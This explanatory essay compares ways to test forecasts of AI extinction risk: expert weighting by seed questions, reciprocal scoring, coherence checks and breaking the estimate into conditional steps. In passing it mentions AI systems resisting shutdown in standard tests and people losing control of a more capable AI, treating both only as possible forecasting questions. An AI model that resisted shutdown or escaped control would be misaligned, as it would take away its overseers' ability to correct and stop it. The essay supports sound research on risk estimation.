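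Experts answer two sets of questions. The targets are the ones the client cares about, which neither data nor models can settle. The seed questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert typically gives three values, which the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The analyst then takes these steps:

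1. Count how many seed answers fall in each of the four bands that the three values mark out. A calibrated expert should see about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers there.
2. Work out how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to do at least this badly by chance. Cooke calls this p-value statistical accuracy.
3. Measure how much narrower the expert's ranges are than a flat spread over all the plausible values. This is the information score.
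4. Multiply the two scores, and give no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score on the seeds.
5. Average the experts' answers to the target questions, using the products as weights.

If $s_i$ is the share of the $N$ seed answers in band $i$, and $p_i$ is the share that should be there, then statistical accuracy is approximately

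$$P\left(\chi^2_3 > 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. Here are three invented experts who have answered ten seed questions, with no cut-off applied.

| Expert | Answers in each band | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 52% |
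| Omar | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 48% |
| Leo | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 0.003 | 0.4% |

Leo's ranges were narrow, but six of the ten correct answers fell outside them, so he gets almost no weight. Suppose the three forecasters then put the risk of AI extinction at 1%, 5% and 30%. The plain average is 12%, and the weighted average is 3%.

Large gaps like this are normal. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that the best expert in a panel typically had a statistical accuracy hundreds of thousands of times that of the worst. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, also by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the same 33 studies were statistically accurate. So it seems sensible to ask experts for seed answers before trusting any of them.

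The classical model and forecasting tournaments don't reward quite the same thing. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) imagines two forecasters who each give 1,000 probabilities of rain, spread evenly from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second is badly miscalibrated, because it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. On the 0-to-1 scale, the first has a Brier score of about 0.17 and the second about 0.08, so the second would win a tournament. Cooke concludes that the Brier score is wrong for his purpose, but most people planning a picnic would rather consult the second forecaster. A high weight in Cooke's model and a superforecaster's record are therefore evidence of somewhat different skills.

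### Whether the seed scores carry over

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the method gives experts a reason to report honestly on each quantity, and how well it performs on questions the analyst didn't use to set the weights.

Experts can sometimes improve their scores under Cooke's method by answering dishonestly. An expert whose ranges catch all ten answers, with five on each side of the middle value, has a statistical accuracy of 0.55. Deliberately missing one can raise it to 0.68, because a calibrated expert should miss about one in ten. Cooke replies that he designed the scores to produce accurate combined forecasts rather than to reward each answer.

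Clemen tested the weighted forecasts by removing one seed question at a time, resetting the weights using the others, and predicting the missing answer. The weighted forecasts beat a plain average in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke replied with a test in which half of the seed questions set the weights for the other half. The weighted forecasts won 20 of 26 comparisons. If weighting made no difference, a result that good would occur only about once in 210 times.

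Cooke also argues that removing seed questions one at a time is unfair to his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, so the combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. The method then gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head has the reverse effect, so the method looks bad on every toss.

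Colson and Cooke ran a larger test on the 33 studies. They set the weights with 80% of the seeds and predicted the other 20%, repeating this for every possible choice of the 80%. The weighted forecasts did better than a plain average in 26 studies (p = 0.001). Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 earlier studies but none when they extended the set to 40, though Lin and Cheng's figures don't match those from Cooke's own software. Cooke invented the method, so an independent test on new studies would be welcome.

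On the seeds that the analyst had held back, the weighted forecasts beat the plain average because they were about twice as informative. They were less well calibrated, with about three-quarters of the plain average's statistical accuracy. More informative forecasts are useful to an engineer who needs a narrower range for the strength of a dyke, but this result gives little support to the claim that good scores on seeds make an extinction estimate better calibrated.

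All of these tests also check whether performance on some seed questions predicts performance on other seed questions. Colson and Cooke note that people rarely observe the targets, which is why they consult experts. So the results show that skill carries over within a set of questions that an analyst has picked from one field. Whether it carries over to the target depends on how similar the target is to those questions, and the analyst has to judge that similarity without a score.

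### What the seeds for AI extinction would be

A volcanologist's seeds and targets can both be about volcanoes. For AI extinction, an analyst could choose among several kinds of seed:

- how fast AI improves, such as next year's score on a benchmark or the amount of computing power behind the largest model
- how AI systems behave, such as how often the next model will resist being shut down in a standard test
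- how institutions respond, such as whether a government will make a company withdraw a model after an accident

The questions about behaviour and institutions seem closest to the disagreement over extinction, but hardly any forecaster has a long record on them. Even these questions leave much of the disagreement untested, since an expert might know very well how often models resist shutdown in tests without knowing whether a much more capable system would succeed, or what it would do next.

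The choice of seeds could also determine which forecasters get the most weight. In the XPT, seeds about AI benchmarks would have favoured the AI experts, while seeds about the price of green hydrogen would have favoured the superforecasters, whose extinction estimates were lower. An analyst who knows both groups' estimates in advance could get almost any answer between them by choosing the seeds. It would be better for the two sides to agree on the seeds before anyone sees the scores.

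Seed questions also don't solve the problem of small probabilities. The lowest probability in the usual format is 5%, so with ten seed questions, a calibrated expert expects an average of only 0.5 answers to fall in the bottom band. This test can expose gross overconfidence like Leo's, but it can't distinguish someone who is reliable at 0.38% from someone who isn't.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The organiser can do this for any question, including one about 2100, and forecasters learn their scores within days.

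One worry is that people will coordinate on an easy answer. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie have to say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, their only way to win is to do it too, provided that everyone who does it reaches the same answer.

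That last condition is a serious problem for AI extinction forecasts. The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts both did a great deal of work and still ended far apart. A forecaster who wants the prize should give an estimate near 0.38% if the other team consists of superforecasters and near 3% if it consists of AI experts. Whoever chooses the other team therefore largely determines the answer.

The paper also has a more general model, in which forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. Each forecaster puts in effort $e$ at a cost $C(e)$, sees a noisy signal of the true answer $\theta$, and chooses a forecast $f$ to maximise

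$$-\alpha(f-\theta)^2 - \pi(f-\bar f)^2 - C(e)$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average of everyone's forecasts, $\alpha$ is how much the forecaster cares about being right, and $\pi$ is the size of the prize. More effort makes the signal more precise. The best forecast is a weighted average of what the forecaster believes about $\theta$ and what they expect others to say. Since everyone's signal is centred on the truth, both equal the forecaster's own signal, so the forecaster does best by reporting it honestly. A larger prize also leads the forecaster to put in more effort.

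Suppose instead that all the signals are centred on $\theta + b$, where $b$ is an error the forecasters share without knowing it. Each forecaster still does best by reporting their own signal. The two teams agree and the organiser pays the prizes, but the answer is wrong by $b$. If $b = -2$ on the log-odds scale, two careful teams would agree on about 0.4% when the right answer was 3%. Reciprocal scoring can therefore reduce carelessness and noise, but it can't reveal transfer error.

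### The two tests of reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues first tried the method on ten questions that did have outcomes. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast quantities such as the oil price, Covid-19 cases in New York and the temperature in Sydney on 30 June. One randomly assigned group could win prizes for accuracy under an ordinary scoring rule. Another could win prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. A further 17 superforecasters competed on accuracy.

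The table shows each group's median error, on a scale where the average control participant scores 0 and lower is better.

| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Ordinary scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who aimed at the superforecasters' answers did about as well on the central forecast as people who aimed at the truth, but slightly worse on the whole range (p = 0.03). Both groups beat the control. This is good evidence that the incentive works when forecasters can find useful data, because in that case the best guess about the oil price is also the best guess about what sensible people will say. It can't show what happens when there is little data.

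The second test took place in August 2020. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year and the next, and how 13 policies or policy packages would change the total. Nobody could ever observe most of these effects. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Both thought that a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, over 40,000 in 2020.

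The forecasts that could be checked against outcomes are less encouraging than the agreement, which the paper presents as a good sign. The forecasters' median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000, near the 75th percentile of their forecasts. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the United States had already passed 300,000 by the end of September. Later research supports some of their policy ranking, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which they ranked first among the single policies. Two independent teams can therefore agree closely on forecasts that are far off.

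Most participants seem to have been honest. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

### Published medians as anchors

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept these results for Covid-19 but doubt that they apply to AI extinction. They say the method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that forecasters have no better way to predict one another. They think the first assumption is doubtful because so little evidence bears on AI extinction. The second has been doubtful since the Forecasting Research Institute published the XPT's medians. A forecaster who has to guess what other superforecasters will say can now look up the 0.38% median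 and adjust it slightly for recent news, without researching the question.

The published median of 0.38% would play the same role as the quick search in the game with Anna, Bob and Charlie, because all the forecasters can find it and know that the others can too. Later estimates may then move closer together without anyone having learned anything about the risk. An organiser could recruit people who haven't seen the earlier numbers, though few experts on AI risk would qualify. Asking less familiar questions, such as the risk given a particular event, might work better because there is no published median to copy.

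Another difficulty is that a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't has an incentive to leave it out, since using it would move their forecast away from the other team's median. Karger and colleagues reply that this rarely matters in a large tournament. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. That assumption is reasonable for an obscure article in a foreign language. But 50 outsiders don't each have a 10% chance of discovering a fact known only inside an AI company, and such facts may be among the most relevant to AI risk.

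In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues claim less for such methods. They call reciprocal scores "silver-standard" measures, which researchers should trust only if they reduce noise and bias or predict things that can be checked. They also suggest pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get some feedback within days. This would train people to predict other forecasters, but it is unclear whether it would also improve their judgment of the risk.

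### Coherence checks

An analyst can check whether a single person's answers obey the laws of probability. Extinction can't be more likely than a population collapse that includes it, and it can't be more likely by 2050 than by 2100. A person who gives a 50% chance of very capable AI this century and a 10% chance of extinction if it arrives can't also put the total risk at 1%, because the first two answers imply a risk of at least 5%.

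Group estimates often appear to fail such checks. Forecasters on the Metaculus website have given a 0.3% chance that humans will go extinct before 2100. A series of linked questions on the same site implied a 12% chance that the population will fall by more than 95% by then, or 3.7% when the site's own algorithm combined the forecasts. At first sight, the forecasters' estimates of the danger seem to depend heavily on how the question is asked.

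Extinction and a 95% fall in population are different events. A 95% fall could leave 400 million people alive, and many people think humanity would then recover. The numbers are consistent if a collapse that severe has about a one-in-40 chance of ending in extinction, or one in 12 with the lower figure. The forecasters may not have realised that their estimates implied this, and they can now ask themselves whether one in 40 seems right.

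Another set of Metaculus answers is harder to reconcile with 0.3%. Forecasters put the existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) at between 9% and 50%, depending on when it arrives. If there is a 90% chance that it arrives this century, the total risk is at least 8%. This total can be higher than the risk of extinction by 2100, because an existential catastrophe could also be a permanent loss of control over the future, or could come after 2100. But for both estimates to be right, no more than about one in 28 of these catastrophes could be an extinction before 2100, and few people who worry about AI would accept that on reflection.

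A group's median estimates can fail to add up because different people answered different questions, and because medians may not add up even when each person's estimates do. Suppose three people estimate the risk from AI, the risk from pandemics and the total of the two. One says 1%, 5% and 6%, another says 5%, 1% and 6%, and the last says 1%, 1% and 2%. Each person's numbers add up, but the medians are 1%, 1% and 6%. An analyst testing coherence should therefore check each person's estimates separately.

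Survey wording can also produce inconsistent answers. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a higher probability to extinction or a similar disaster caused by an inability to control AI than to one caused by AI in general, although the first is a special case of the second. They also expected machines to match people at every task by 2047 but not to be able to automate all jobs until 2116. Such answers suggest that many respondents hadn't thought much about the numbers, which is a reason to give their estimates less weight.

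AI forecasters are easier to test than people because they can answer thousands of related questions without getting bored or remembering their earlier answers. A researcher can ask a system for the probability of an event and of its opposite, reword the question, or ask about two events separately and together. The size of any contradiction can be measured, without waiting for an outcome, as the risk-free profit someone could make from it. Suppose a system puts extinction by 2100 at 4% and survival at 92%. Someone who could buy a bet paying $1 on each outcome at those prices would spend 96 cents and be certain to collect $1, so the contradiction is worth 4 cents.

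Researchers could also check whether the more coherent systems are more accurate on questions that do have outcomes. If they are, coherence would be a useful early sign of quality. A system could still pass a coherence test by repeating a published figure and deriving its other estimates from it.

Checking for coherence can reveal that some estimates are wrong, but coherent estimates aren't necessarily accurate. Someone who puts AI extinction at 90% and someone who puts it at one in a million can both be coherent, as was Kadane's forecaster who was certain of rain on every odd-numbered day. A forecaster who notices that estimates of 0.3% and 9% contradict each other learns that at least one is wrong, but not which, and can remove the contradiction by changing either one.

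### Splitting the estimate into steps

The remaining method is to break the estimate into parts and find out which of them can have a record. A forecaster might write

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{built}) \times P(\text{control lost} \mid \text{built}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{control lost})$$

where "built" means that someone develops AI far more capable than people by 2100. With 60%, 10% and 20%, the answer is 1.2%. This assumes that AI can cause extinction only by this route, so someone who also worries about people using AI as a weapon would need to add more terms.

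| Step | What can be scored soon | What kind of record is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI exists | Benchmarks, revenue, the share of work that AI does | A good one, within a few years |
| People lose control of it | Safety tests, accidents, how companies and governments respond | A partial one, from weaker systems |
| Everyone dies as a result | Nothing | None |

A good record on the first step, predicting AI milestones, would be evidence that a forecaster can predict future milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject extinction forecasts, agree, but they warn that a milestone precise enough to score may not mean much. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% but think policymakers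 can learn very little from it.

On the second step, forecasters can be scored on their predictions of how today's systems behave and how quickly people notice and fix the problems. These scores are weaker evidence about forecasts for later systems. If companies contain a hundred failures by systems less capable than their engineers, that may be little evidence that they can contain the first failure by a system more capable than their engineers.

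Forecasters can never build a record on the last step, the probability of extinction if people lose control of AI. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, so nobody can score this one unless people lose control. Even then, "no" is the only answer anyone could record, as with any other extinction question.

The first two steps can still set an upper limit on the total risk. If a record established their probabilities as 60% and 10%, the risk by this route could not exceed 6%, whatever happens after people lose control. Someone who claimed 30% would have to dispute one of those two steps, which can be at least partly tested. There is no similar lower limit, because the probability of the last step could be close to zero.

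### Choosing indicators

Forecasters can also link their estimate to a particular event. Suppose the forecaster with the 1.2% estimate gives a 20% chance that an AI system will cause an accident that kills at least 50 people by 2030. They put the risk of extinction at 4% if this happens and 0.5% if it doesn't:

$$0.2 \times 4\% + 0.8 \times 0.5\% = 1.2\%$$

In 2030, anyone can score the 20% and check whether the forecaster has moved to 4% or 0.5% as promised, or has good reasons not to. The second check is a useful test of honesty and makes bad news harder to explain away, but it doesn't test the 4% or the 0.5%. Another forecaster might think a deadly accident would make extinction less likely by leading governments to act, and no result in 2030 would settle which of them was right.

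Karger and colleagues recommend using clusters of such indicators. Their example is a scenario in which AI causes major disruption to white-collar work by about 2040. In 2015, experts nominated early signs that they thought would be strongly related to that outcome but only weakly related to one another. Weak relationships between the signs matter because five benchmarks that all rise together provide little more information than one. The experts had to rely on informed hunches about how strongly each sign was related to the outcome, since nobody can measure that before the outcome happens. Researchers can check the hunches about job disruption in 2040, but they can't check similar hunches about extinction.

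A good indicator must also be one the two sides disagree about, unlike many of the XPT's short-run questions. Organisers could ask each side to name an event before 2030 that would change its mind, then keep only the events to which the sides give very different probabilities. If the organisers can't find any, the sides probably disagree about the last step, and no near-term record will resolve that disagreement.

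Splitting an estimate into steps can also mislead. If a forecaster lists four things that must all go wrong for extinction to happen, and gives each a 50% chance, the risk comes out at about 6%. Listing four things that must all go right to prevent extinction, with the same 50% each, gives a risk of about 94%. Both calculations are coherent, so forecasters should try the split in both directions before relying on either answer.

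### Which premise each method supports

A calibration record supports trust in an extinction estimate only if the forecaster is well calibrated on scored questions, judges extinction in the same way, and belongs to a group of forecasters whose calibration carries over to unscored questions. The four methods support different parts of this argument.

| Method | Premise it bears on | Where it stops |
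|---|---|---|
| Classical model | Calibration, tested nearer the subject | Seeds may not resemble the target |
| Reciprocal scoring | The same way of judging, because forecasters have a reason to take as much care | Errors that everyone shares |
| Coherence checks | The same way of judging, but only as a means of refuting it | A coherent estimate can be badly wrong |
| Conditional steps | Carrying over, for the early steps | Extinction once control is lost |

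Organisers could combine these methods. Seed questions drawn from the first two steps could identify forecasters who understand AI and the institutions around it. Coherence checks could remove those who contradict themselves, and reciprocal scoring could give the rest a reason to work hard on the last step. Such a panel would deserve more weight than one chosen for its record on elections. Its members might still disagree about the last step as widely as the XPT's participants did. If so, the organisers should publish the spread of answers, because a median would hide the disagreement that their selection had not resolved.
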